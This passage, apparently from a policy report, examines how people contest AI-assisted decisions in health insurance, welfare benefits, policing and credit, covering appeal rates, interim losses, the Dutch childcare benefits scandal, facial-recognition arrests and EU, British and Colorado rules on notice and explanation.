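### Who appeals, and who wins

Estimates of how often Americans contest health insurance denials vary widely. *Health Insurance Claim Denials* (Horný and Hoagland, 2026) reports that people with individual insurance plans appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023. In the Commonwealth Fund's 2025 survey of 4,589 privately insured adults, about half of those who remembered a denial in their household said they had challenged it.

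The two figures measure different things. Insurers' records include every denied claim, even those a billing clerk handled without the patient ever hearing of them. The survey includes only denials that people knew about and remembered, and respondents may have counted a phone call as a "challenge". Much of the gap may therefore come from people who never learned of the denial or saw nothing wrong with it.

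Among people who knew about a refusal of prior authorisation but did not appeal, 43% doubted an appeal would make a difference, 34% were unsure they had the right to appeal, and 32% did not know whom to contact, according to AJMC's *How Often Do Health Insurers Deny Doctor-Recommended Care?* (2026). Their pessimism had some basis, since a third of those who did challenge such a refusal got nothing, while 30% got the recommended care and 25% got approval for something else. The official overturn rate in Medicare Advantage is much higher, but it covers different patients and counts partial reversals as successes.

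Income affects whether a claim is denied, whether the denial is contested and whether it is reversed. UMass Amherst's *Low-income Patients Experience Greatest Financial Burden from Health Insurance Claim Denials* (2025) summarises a study by Michal Horný, Olivia Yu and Alex Hoagland of 51,299 denied claims from privately insured adults between 2017 and 2019. Patients with household incomes below $50,000 were the least likely to have a denial contested and the least likely to have it reversed. The difference in reversals was small. Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Patients with lower incomes less likely to have insurance claim denials overturned* (2025) gives about 48% for this group and 52% for patients with incomes above $100,000. But earlier work by the same team had found that low-income patients were also 43% more likely to have claims for preventive care denied in the first place.

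Patients from historically marginalised groups were generally less likely than white patients to have a denial contested but more likely to win when one was contested, possibly because they contested only the most obvious mistakes. Education made no detectable difference to contesting or winning, which suggests that time, money or the quality of the doctor's billing office may matter more. Yaver also found that poorer people appealed less, but that Black patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, were less likely to win. The two studies cover different patients, and Yaver relied on people's own reports of their appeals.

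Horný and his colleagues could not tell whether the patient or the doctor's office had contested a claim. The difference matters because about two in five denials came from billing or processing mistakes, which an office can often fix by resubmitting the claim. But *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care* (Hoagland, Yu and Horný, 2024) found that more than two thirds of denied claims for preventive services were never resubmitted by the doctor. A patient's chance of correction may therefore depend on whether the doctor has enough staff to argue with insurers.

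In *Variation in medical claim denials*, Weinreb and Landon (2026) used 234 million claims from 2019 to compare "safety-net" hospitals and clinicians, the fifth of providers with the largest share of low-income patients, with all other providers. They counted any resubmission as an appeal and weighted claims by value.

| Type of claim | Provider | First refused | Refusals later paid | Refused for good |
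|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' services | Safety-net | 13.6% | 46.2% | 7.3% |
| | Other | 9.2% | 51.3% | 4.5% |
| Inpatient care | Safety-net | 18.3% | 64.0% | 6.6% |
| | Other | 14.7% | 70.7% | 4.3% |
| Outpatient care | Safety-net | 13.3% | 57.8% | 5.6% |
| | Other | 12.9% | 50.9% | 6.3% |

Safety-net providers had more claims refused in all three categories and recovered fewer of them in two. The gaps were much the same after Weinreb and Landon adjusted for the mix of insurers. Safety-net providers may have fewer billing staff or less power to negotiate with insurers, and their patients more often move in and out of coverage. They may also deliver more low-value care, in which case some of the extra refusals would be right. The data do not include the reasons for refusal. Since these claims mostly concern care already given, the hospital often bears the loss first, and patients bear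 part of it later if the hospital cuts services or bills them.

A better first decision can still help when access to appeals is unequal. *Fairness Drift* (2026) examined property-tax assessments in Cook County, which includes Chicago, after officials adopted a new algorithm that reduced the overassessment of cheaper homes relative to expensive ones. Owners of expensive homes appealed more often and won larger reductions, but the algorithm's improvement in fairness carried through to the values used for the final tax bills. Appeals changed the assessment in only about 15% of the sales studied, so most owners kept the value the algorithm gave them. For people who seldom appeal, improving the first decision may help more than improving the tribunal.

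### What a system learns from people who appeal

An appeal also produces information about whether the first decision was right, and the vendor may use that information to retrain the system. This creates a version of what statisticians call the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are visible for only some cases. The bail decisions discussed earlier are one example, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains. Lending is another, since a bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the data available for testing a new system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve.

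Suppose an agency refuses 5,000 claims from each of two groups, and 1,000 of the refusals in each group are wrong. In the first group 40% of the wrongly refused people appeal, and in the second 5% do. If 80% of these appeals succeed in both groups, the agency corrects 320 errors in the first group and 40 in the second. If the system's vendor treats every refusal that still stands as correct, the error rate appears to be 6.4% in the first group and 0.8% in the second, when it is actually 20% in both. A vendor relying on these records would work on the first group's errors and ignore the second group's.

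If the vendor leaves the untested refusals out of the training data, it avoids labelling them all as correct, but it then has 400 wrongly refused appellants to learn from in the first group and 50 in the second. Those 50 may be quite unlike the 950 who didn't appeal. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a theoretical example of how badly this can go wrong. A system accepts only one type of person, and all of them have good outcomes. Retraining on those outcomes moves the system to the most extreme version of its rule. The data include no outcomes for the people it rejects, so retraining can't correct the rule.

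*Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) shows that selection can reverse a bias against the group with fewer visible cases. If prejudiced managers hire only exceptional Black applicants, employee records will make Black applicants look unusually good, and a system trained on those records will recommend more of them than it would if the managers had been fair. Similarly, if marginalised patients contest only the clearest mistakes and usually win, a system trained only on appealed cases might approve their requests too readily. The vendor cannot tell which way the bias runs without finding out the right answer for some people who did not appeal, for example through random audits.

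A system that looks up similar past cases before it decides can repeat old errors even without retraining. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested this with language models and a store of 780 cases based on public policies. When the researchers reversed every stored outcome, a DeepSeek model's agreement with human answers fell about 24 percentage points from its level with intact outcomes. Two other models, Opus and Sol, did not lose accuracy from the reversal, but both matched the human answers less often with intact past cases than with none. An agency that stores uncontested refusals as precedents could therefore pass one claimant's uncorrected error on to others, depending on the model.

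Mello and colleagues warn of a related danger with tools that predict which appeals will succeed. If an insurer has wrongly rejected a certain kind of appeal for years, the tool will predict that similar appeals will fail. Fewer doctors will then appeal, and the insurer will have even less reason to change.

### Lawyers, advocates and letters written by AI

Advisers can help at every stage of contesting a decision, but studies of legal aid often measure only whether people win. James Greiner and Cassandra Pattanayak's *Randomized Evidence in Legal Assistance* (2012) studied people contesting decisions about unemployment benefits in Massachusetts. Researchers randomly offered some of them free representation by Harvard law students. The offer made no statistically significant difference to whether they won, and it delayed the outcome. Some people without an offer found help elsewhere. Everyone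 in the trial had already recognised a problem and contacted a legal aid office, so the trial could not measure how help would affect people who would otherwise never have appealed.

Representation made a large difference in another randomised trial, which Greiner, Pattanayak and Jonathan Hennessy reported in *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (2013). Among tenants facing eviction, about two thirds of those offered a lawyer kept their homes, compared with about one third of those offered only limited help. Eagly and Shafer found that 21% of detained immigrants with lawyers succeeded, compared with 2% of those without. But lawyers may have taken the more promising cases, so that gap could overstate how much a lawyer would help an average detainee.

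Cheaper help can also recover money. Consumer assistance programmes, which advise people in disputes with health insurers, recovered more than $18 million for patients in the first year of federal grants, according to the Commonwealth Fund. The grants have ended, but 31 states still run such programmes. Patients can also use a free tool that accompanies ProPublica's *Find Out Why Health Insurance Denied Your Claim* to generate a letter requesting the insurer's notes and documents on their case. These records help patients recognise an error before they decide whether to appeal, and some have found recordings of calls in which company staff introduced the mistake.

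AI can now write appeals. PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals* describes Claimable, which charges $50 a case and reports that about three in four users get their denial reversed, and Counterforce Health, a non-profit whose service is free. Claimable's figure has no comparison group, and patients in Medicare Advantage plans already win about four in five appeals. The tools may therefore help more by leading people to appeal who would otherwise have given up than by improving their chance of winning. If users win no more often than other appellants, but twice as many wronged people appeal, the number of corrected errors still doubles.

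AI-written appeals can contain errors. In *Decreasing Administrative Effort Related to Non-Approval of Image-guidED Procedures*, McCarthy, Ramalingam and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists assess appeal letters that language models wrote for a simulated case. The radiologists found the letters useful as templates in 73% of assessments and usually expected to spend less than ten minutes editing them, but they flagged fabricated or unsupported statements in a third of assessments. ChatGPT-4o made up 29% of its references, and three offline models made up 80% of theirs. Newer models have replaced all four, so these rates are a poor guide to current tools.

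A doctor can check such a letter, but a patient or litigant acting alone often can't. Cheong and colleagues report that by April 2026 one tracker had recorded 1,345 incidents in which courts identified fabricated citations, and that 803 of the people responsible were representing themselves. A court may then doubt the rest of their case, even if it is sound. Public defenders could check the output, but most of the 17 people working in public defence whom Cheong and colleagues interviewed had not used AI professionally, because of its cost, office rules, poor results and the risk of exposing clients' secrets. The interviewees saw the most promise in tools that search large volumes of evidence, which could leave more time for clients.

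If insurers also automate their refusals, the two sides may end up exchanging automated letters. *‘Risks of supercharged flaws’ persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say*, in Becker's Payer Issues, describes the early stages, in which doctors use AI-drafted appeals to answer refusals they blame on insurers' tools. Horný and Hoagland argue that automation has made it much cheaper for insurers to deny claims they will eventually have to pay, which could lead them to deny more of the doubtful claims.

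Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 1,000 requests for care, and patients appeal 10% of the refusals and win 80% of those appeals. The appeals correct 80 errors and leave 920. If AI tools raise the appeal rate to 50%, appeals correct 400 errors and leave 600. But if cheaper refusals also lead the insurer to wrongly refuse 2,000 requests, appeals correct 800 errors and leave 1,200. More patients then go without care they were entitled to than at the start, even though the appeal rate is five times as high.

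The insurer might instead refuse fewer valid requests because, as in the earlier threshold example, more appeals would make wrongful refusals more expensive for it. It is not known which effect will prevail. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* notes that there are no public data on whether AI makes insurance decisions better or worse. If refusals do multiply, the extra losses will fall mainly on patients who do not appeal. An AI tool cannot help patients who never learn of the refusal, and it can do little for those too ill to open the letter.

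## Who bears the loss while a dispute is pending

Even a claimant who appeals and wins has to wait months for the ruling. In that time, the deploying organisation can either act on its decision and correct it later if it proves wrong, or suspend it until someone has tested it. If it acts, the people it wrongly decided against bear the interim loss. If it waits and the decision was right, taxpayers or third parties bear the loss from the delay.

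An appeal has suspensive effect if it stops the decision from taking effect until the appeal is over. German administrative law gives most appeals this effect, but not appeals against withdrawing or cutting basic income support for jobseekers. In those cases, the jobseeker has to ask a court to suspend the decision. Under Dutch law, a decision takes effect despite an appeal unless a statute provides otherwise.

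Suspensive effect only preserves what the person already had. It keeps money coming to someone whose benefit an agency wants to stop, but it does nothing for the disabled woman in the earlier example, whose claim the agency refused at the outset. She would need an interim payment. Patients in Medicare's WISeR pilot similarly go without treatment while they wait.

### Two American rulings on stopping benefits

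The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned New York City residents on welfare. When a caseworker and a supervisor agreed that someone no longer qualified, the city sent a letter proposing to stop the payments. The recipient had seven days to ask a higher official for a review, but could respond only in writing. If that official agreed with the caseworker, the payments stopped at once. The recipient could then have a full hearing before an independent officer, and received the missing money if they won. State rules allowed 22 working days for the hearing and decision, but officials admitted in court that they did not keep to this limit. One plaintiff had lost his payments for refusing drug counselling, although he said he did not use drugs. The city restored his payments the day after he sued.

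The Court held that the Constitution requires a hearing before welfare payments stop. The recipient must be able to appear in person, question witnesses and bring a lawyer, and the decision-maker must not have taken part in the original decision. The Court's main reason was that stopping welfare could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". It added that someone struggling to find food is in a poor position to fight a bureaucracy. It accepted that the city would pay some ineligible people in the meantime and probably never recover the money, but thought prompt hearings could limit this cost.

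Justice Black objected that the government would have to keep paying people money it had never owed them, even if they had committed fraud. He also predicted that agencies would investigate new applicants for longer before paying them. If he was right, people still waiting for a first payment would bear part of the cost of protecting existing recipients.

Six years later, the Court reached the opposite result in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. George Eldridge had received disability insurance since 1968. In 1972 he told the state agency that his condition had not improved, but after reading reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, the agency concluded that he was no longer disabled. He disputed this in writing, and his benefits stopped. The majority opinion, which appears in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976), tells courts to weigh three factors:

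- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of it, and the likely value of extra safeguards
- the government's interest, including the money and staff that extra safeguards would require

On the private interest, the Court reasoned that disability insurance does not depend on income, so recipients are less likely than welfare recipients to be destitute without it. It thought a hearing would do little to reduce the risk of error, because disability decisions rest mostly on doctors' reports rather than on which witness to believe. Eldridge could also see his file and reply to it. On the government's interest, the Court expected most people to use every appeal if payments continued, and warned that the cost might "come out of the pockets of the deserving".

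The hardship could still be severe. The Court acknowledged that the wait for a decision after a hearing exceeded a year and that disabled people could rarely take a temporary job. Justice Brennan's dissent noted that Eldridge's family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession. The parties disagreed about how often the agency was wrong, citing reversal rates from 3.3% to 58.6% depending on which decisions they counted. The Court gave these figures limited weight, partly because claimants could submit new evidence on appeal.

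The Court's confidence in the written file is harder to justify when an AI tool assembles the file and may miss a decisive document. Recipients have a right to see the file, but this helps only those who notice that the document is missing.

Congress has since given many disability recipients some of the protection that the Court refused. If the agency decides they have recovered, they can usually keep their payments until a judge at the agency rules, provided they meet a short deadline for asking. If they lose, the agency can demand the money back, although it sometimes waives the debt. That risk may discourage the people who most need the payments from asking to keep them.

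### What it costs to keep paying

Suppose 1,000 people each appeal an agency's decision to stop their benefit of 900 a month, and 30% of those decisions are wrong. Each appeal takes eight months, so 7,200 is at stake in each case.

| While appeals are pending | Who bears the loss | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The agency stops paying | 300 rightful claimants | 2.16 million, until they receive arrears |
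| The agency keeps paying and recovers nothing | The state | 5.04 million |
| The agency keeps paying and later recovers 40% from those who lose | The state | 3.02 million |

With 40% recovery, the state loses 1.4 times as much by paying as rightful claimants lose by not being paid. Paying is therefore better if a unit lost by a rightful claimant counts for more than 1.4 times a unit lost by the state. If q is the share of terminations that are wrong and r is the share of overpayments that the state recovers, the required weight is:

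(1 − q)(1 − r) / q

If only 10% of the terminations were wrong, the required weight would be 5.4, and if half were wrong, it would be 0.6.

There are good arguments for both a high weight and a low one. Rightful claimants eventually get their 2.16 million, but the state never recovers its 3.02 million. For someone who can borrow cheaply, late payment costs only a little interest. Even the disabled woman in the earlier example paid just 524 in interest and late fees on 7,200 of delayed benefit, a weight of 0.07. A weight of 1.4 would require the average rightful claimant to suffer harm worth 10,080 that the arrears did not repair. An eviction or a lasting decline in health could easily do that much harm, but a claimant with savings would probably suffer far less.

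Many economists also give more weight to money lost by poorer people. The Green Book, the British Treasury's guide to appraising policies, has used a formula in which a pound is worth about 2.5 times as much to someone on half the average income as to someone on the average. This weighting favours paying benefits during the dispute if taxpayers on average incomes bear the state's loss. But if the agency has a fixed budget and covers the loss by cutting other benefits, as the Court feared in *Eldridge*, poor people bear the loss whether or not it pays.

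The rule can also change behavior. If continued payments attracted another 500 appeals from people with no valid claim, the state's loss would rise to 5.18 million and the required weight to 2.4. But the agency would also have a reason to decide faster, because each month it cut from the wait in the original example would save it 378,000. An agency that stops paying and owes no interest gains from delay.

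An agency could limit the cost by continuing payments only to people with little savings, or by paying part of the benefit. Either would fit claimants' needs better than the line between *Goldberg* and *Eldridge*, which treats everyone in a programme alike. Suspensive effect protects only people who appeal. If the agency also kept paying until the appeal deadline passed, a claimant would have time to find an adviser before the money stopped.

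### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax administration wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. It demanded repayment of entire allowances, often tens of thousands of euros, and many families had to pay long before anyone properly tested the accusation.

The benefit covered between a third and 96% of an hourly childcare rate, depending on parents' income. The administration paid first and checked later, usually after parents had spent the money on childcare. In 2013, news reports revealed that a gang had helped Bulgarian migrants claim other benefits, which were also paid before being checked, and then leave the country. The wrongful payments totalled about €4 million, and parliament demanded stricter enforcement.

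From that year, the administration used a risk model to select childcare benefit applications for closer inspection. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model learned from past applications and scored applicants without Dutch nationality as higher risk. An official then reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand but received no explanation of the score, and so knew that a family had been flagged as high risk but not what to check.

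Investigators also made serious errors without the model. A special team looked for childcare agencies that might be helping parents commit fraud, and often treated all of an agency's clients as suspects. It assumed that 80% of them were guilty, though the administration had no figures to support this. In the best-known case, a judge found no fraud at an Eindhoven agency in 2012, and visits to 16 of its childminders the next year found none either. In April 2014, the administration still classed 317 of the agency's clients as fraudsters. Almost all of them had dual nationality.

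The rules also allowed the administration to demand repayment of the full benefit over a small mistake, such as a missing signature or an undeclared change in income. They affected about 8,000 parents. The law had no hardship clause, and the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld the demands for years. In October 2019 it changed its position and ruled that the administration could consider whether a demand was proportionate. Before then, even a parent who appealed promptly and explained the mistake had little chance of success.

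In the Eindhoven case, the administration stopped payments before it had examined each family's circumstances. Debt collection then made the losses worse. People who owed benefit money could normally repay what they could afford for two years, and the administration then stopped pursuing the rest. It denied this arrangement to parents it labelled as having acted with intent or gross negligence. An internal memo from 2016 recommended applying that label automatically to anyone who owed more than €3,000, although it is unclear whether staff did so. Under that rule, a large debt could be treated as evidence of guilt and disqualify the parent from affordable repayments. Australia's Robodebt scheme also pursued welfare recipients for debts that many did not owe.

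The authorities placed more than 1,600 children of affected parents in care between 2015 and 2021. Statistics Netherlands later compared the families with similar ones and found no sign that the scandal had made such placements more likely, though this does not rule out a link in individual families. In September 2026, EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* reported that a promised re-examination of all the placement files would not go ahead for now.

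The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the administration who had warned her superiors in 2017 that it was acting wrongly, is now the state secretary in charge of compensation. *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Palmen, 2026) reports 69,577 applications and 43,753 recognised victims by the end of 2025. Each recognised parent receives at least €30,000. The compensation formula includes a quarter of the amount the parent wrongly lost, for material harm, and €500 for every half-year the problems lasted (about €83 a month), for distress. The average award was €40,418, but 61% of parents received only the minimum, and those with greater losses have to claim the rest separately.

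Some parents are still waiting for that money. The government set up several routes for further compensation, one of them through a foundation. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported in September that the foundation was settling about 300 claims a month and needed to settle at least 675 to meet the government's target of the end of 2027. Moinat's parliamentary questions that month, *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), put the wait before the foundation took up a claim at 180 days. By the end of 2025, the compensation office had also received 19,903 formal objections to its decisions and dealt with 11,200. It upheld 37% of those it ruled on, at least in part. Because of the long waits, the office owes interest on most of its payments, and it was also late in paying that interest.

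Compensation decisions can also be wrong in both directions. An initial quick check missed about 14,740 parents whom a fuller assessment later accepted as victims. NL Times (2026), in *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, based on internal documents and seven people involved, which found that the ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims. If so, at €30,000 or more each, these errors cost at least €600 million. *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (Hart van Nederland, 2026) reports that the ministry is not reclaiming the money and that the extra cases delayed help for real victims.

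The budget is approaching €12 billion, as NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reported in October 2026. That is about €270,000 for each recognised parent, although the budget also pays for debt relief, staff, and schemes for children and former partners. The total could still rise. On 25 November, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, according to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) put questions to the government about the ruling the following week in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

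### Arrests after a facial-recognition match

The Dutch government can at least return money, but when police arrest the wrong person, nobody can give back the time that person spent in custody.

Facial-recognition software compares an image of a suspect, often from a security camera, with a database of photographs, and lists the people who look most similar. It can produce a list even if the culprit is not in the database. An analyst usually chooses a candidate from the list, and a detective decides what to do next.

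In October 2018, a thief stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. A facial-recognition search produced an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams. Detectives put his picture in a photo line-up, and a security contractor who had seen the shop's video but not the theft itself picked him out. In January 2020, officers arrested Williams outside his home in front of his wife and young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Fifteen months had passed since the theft, so taking a few more days to check where he had been would have set the investigation back very little.

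A line-up is a weak check on a match because the software has already found someone who resembles the culprit. Suppose the software's candidate is guilty in 60 of 100 searches, and witnesses pick out 48 of those 60 (80%). If the 40 innocent candidates looked no more like the culprit than the other five people in each line-up, witnesses who guessed would pick about seven of them, and 12% of the candidates identified would be innocent. If their resemblance led witnesses to pick half of them, 20 innocent candidates would be identified, and the share would rise to 29%.

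In June 2024, Detroit settled a lawsuit by Williams for $300,000 and agreed to change its rules. Its police may no longer arrest someone based only on a match, or on a match followed directly by a line-up. They need independent and reliable evidence linking a matched person to the crime before putting that person in a line-up. Phone records placing the person at the scene might qualify. The police also agreed to train officers in the technology's risks and to review cases since 2017 in which they had used it to obtain an arrest warrant. The rules are stricter in one respect than the EU requirement that two people confirm a match, because they require evidence other than the pictures. They will also delay or prevent some arrests of guilty people, and victims and the public will bear that loss.

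Police elsewhere have continued to make such arrests. A *Washington Post* investigation in January 2025 found that 15 American police departments had arrested people after a facial recognition match without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. That April, New York police arrested Trevis Williams for indecent exposure after a match and a photo line-up, although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. He spent more than two days in jail. Detroit's rules would have required other evidence before the line-up.

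In July 2025, officers arrested Angela Lipps at her home in Tennessee over bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. A detective had compared the software's match with her driving-licence and social-media photographs and judged that she was the woman in the bank's video. The case collapsed after bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, but by then she had spent more than five months in jail. By her account, she lost her home and car because she could not pay her bills from jail. A prompt check of the bank records would have prevented almost all of this harm.

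### When acting first is justified

Suspending a decision during a dispute can also cause irreversible harm. If a social worker leaves a child with a violent parent until a court has heard all the evidence, the child may be injured or killed in the meantime. The Court in *Goldberg* recognised that officials can sometimes act before a hearing when delay threatens the public, and cited earlier cases in which they had seized spoiled food and mislabelled vitamins. Unlike the poisoning of customers, a wrongful seizure of food can be remedied later, because the trader can claim the food's value.

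The case for acting before investigating depends on how soon someone will review the decision. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a child is in serious danger. Leaving an endangered child at home for a week does harm worth 50, and removing a safe child for a week does harm worth 5. If workers wait a week while they investigate, the expected harm is 10. If they remove the child immediately and a court hears the case within a week, the expected harm is 4, so removal is better. But if the court takes three months, and separating a safe child for that long does harm worth 60, the expected harm of immediate removal rises to 48. It would then be better to leave the child at home during an urgent week-long investigation.

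Under English law, police can remove a child from serious danger without a court order, but for no more than 72 hours. An emergency court order initially lasts at most eight days. Both measures expire without the family having to win an appeal.

A risk score alone would rarely justify such a removal. A high score from the Colorado tool, for example, may be a good reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence that the child is in danger tonight. The workers also need evidence of immediate danger, such as a credible new allegation.

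The same reasoning can justify a brief hold on a benefit payment. If an agency suspects that a thief has changed a claimant's bank details, it can freeze the next payment and phone the claimant that day, which protects both the claimant and the taxpayer. The Dutch administration had no such reason to collect disputed debts immediately, because parents had already spent the money on childcare and waiting for a proper review would not have increased the overpayment.

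Sometimes a smaller step can prevent the harm while the dispute continues. A violent parent can move out so that the child stays at home, or a relative can move in. A court can summon a suspect who seems unlikely to flee or hurt anyone, who can then produce an alibi without spending a night in a cell.

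## Notice, reasons and the burden of proof

People can appeal only decisions they know about. To have much chance of success, they also need to know that an AI system took part, what evidence it used and what would change the result. Without reasons, a claimant can only repeat her original claim and hope for a different result.

Secrecy also hides errors that affect whole groups. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) gives the example of a bank whose website automatically refuses a customer a loan. The customer does not see why, or whether the system refuses a disproportionate share of women.

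### A refusal that a claimant can answer

The table imagines two letters to the disabled woman in the earlier example, whose specialist's letter the agency's AI system overlooked.

| What she needs to know | Vague letter | Letter she can answer |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | "Your claim was unsuccessful" | The agency refused the claim on 3 March and will make no payments |
| The part AI played | No mention | Software summarised her records and drafted the refusal, and a caseworker approved it |
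| The evidence | "All available information" | Her claim form and two reports from her family doctor, with dates |
| The reason | "You do not meet our criteria" | No specialist has confirmed that she cannot walk 50 metres |
| What would change the result | No mention | A specialist's report confirming it |
| How to contest it | "You may have a right of appeal" | She can ask by 3 April, online, by phone or by post, and a different officer will read the full file |

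The second letter would show her at once that the specialist's letter was missing from the list of evidence, so she would not have to wait until the second month for an adviser to notice. In the earlier chain of probabilities, 60% of wrongly refused claimants recognised the mistake, and appeals corrected about 13% of wrong refusals. If better letters raised recognition to 80%, appeals would correct 17%. If the letters also led 45% of claimants who recognised the mistake to appeal, instead of 30%, appeals would correct 26%.

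Colorado's draft rules for its new law on automated decisions, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026), contain many of these elements. Under the August draft, a company could not simply attribute a refusal to its "internal standards or policies", but could cite the applicant's credit score and length of employment. It would have to disclose any score that was a main reason for the refusal, along with the data behind it, and identify any missing information it needed. It would also have to send the notice by two routes, such as email and post, where possible. Michigan's unemployment agency might have reached many more of the people it accused of fraud if it had used two routes.

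The draft is weaker on medical decisions. It accepts "the applicant's health condition information" as a specific enough reason, but that reason would not have led the disabled woman to the missing letter. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the rules by graduate student Kerry Thornhill, argues that people need to know the grounds of a decision before they can investigate what went wrong. The department issued a revised draft in October.

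### How a human signature can remove a right

The EU's main data-protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Organisations must also disclose that an Article 22 decision is automated and give "meaningful information about the logic involved".

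The word "solely" in Article 22 excludes many joint decisions. Suppose two agencies use the same tool, with the same error rate. One sends out the tool's refusals automatically, while the other has a caseworker approve each refusal after a 30-second glance and describes its decisions as human. If a court accepts that description, claimants at the second agency lose the protection of Article 22, although their refusals are just as likely to be wrong.

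European regulators' guidance addresses this tactic by requiring meaningful involvement from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. But claimants cannot see how long a caseworker spent on their file. When drivers in Britain and Portugal challenged Uber's decisions to deactivate their accounts for alleged fraud, a Dutch court accepted in 2021 that Uber's staff had reviewed the cases. The drivers won on that point on appeal in 2023 because Uber had to prove what its reviewers had done, and the appeal court found that it had not shown the review to be much more than symbolic.

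The EU's Court of Justice closed another gap in *SCHUFA* in December 2023. A German lender had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without this ruling, SCHUFA could have avoided explaining the score by saying it had made no decision, while the lender could have said it did not know how the score worked.

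*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, concerned a mobile-phone company that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the credit agency had actually used the customer's data to reach the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The agency might meet this duty by showing how far different personal data would have changed the outcome, an approach close to the one in the fifth row of the table.

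Neither ruling covers a caseworker who uses an AI score as one consideration among several. The score may still lead the caseworker to make a mistake, but Article 22 would probably not apply.

### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU AI Act's rules on notice and explanation cover joint decisions as well as solely automated ones, so they still apply when a caseworker signs off on the decision. Under Article 26(11), organisations that use certain high-risk systems to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must tell those people about the system. Article 86 gives a person a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of any decision that is based on the system's output, has legal or similarly significant effects, and is, in the person's view, harmful to their health, safety or rights.

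The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments the European Parliament adopted in June 2026, delayed much of this. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) reports that most duties for the listed high-risk uses now start on 2 December 2027. According to *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025), the Act will take full effect in 2028.

| EU rule | What it gives the affected person | Position in December 2026 |
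|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 and related rights | Human intervention and an explanation for solely automated decisions | In force |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Notice of certain uses of AI, such as chatbots | In force since 2 August 2026, with some exceptions |
| AI Act, Article 26(11) | Notice that a high-risk system helped to make a decision | Due on 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role and of the decision | Probably little practical effect before December 2027 |

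Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties. If the amendments did not change its start date, it has formally applied since August 2026. But it depends on the rules that define a high-risk system, and those rules do not yet apply to these uses, so a claimant would struggle to rely on it.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendments for postponing the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems without fixing them. The delay helps organisations, but people harmed by joint decisions will have to wait longer for notice and reasons.

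Even in 2027, some influential tools may fall outside these articles. The Act exempts systems that only do a preparatory task, unless they profile people. An agency might argue that a tool for finding documents in a medical file, like the one that searches veterans' records, is only preparatory.

### Britain and Colorado

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, generally allows organisations to make significant decisions without human involvement if they offer certain safeguards. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what counts.

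Colorado repealed its original AI Act before it took effect and replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The new law covers technology that "materially influences" a decision, even if a person makes the final choice.

| | Britain | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the organisation must tell | People subject to a significant decision without meaningful human involvement | People whose decisions the technology will influence, for which a public notice is enough, and, within 30 days, anyone who receives an adverse decision |
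| Who may demand human review | The same people | Anyone who receives an adverse decision, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Main exemptions | Decisions with meaningful human involvement; police and intelligence services follow separate rules | Fraud prevention, tools that only organise or summarise information, most health-care decisions, and insurers covered by a separate state law |

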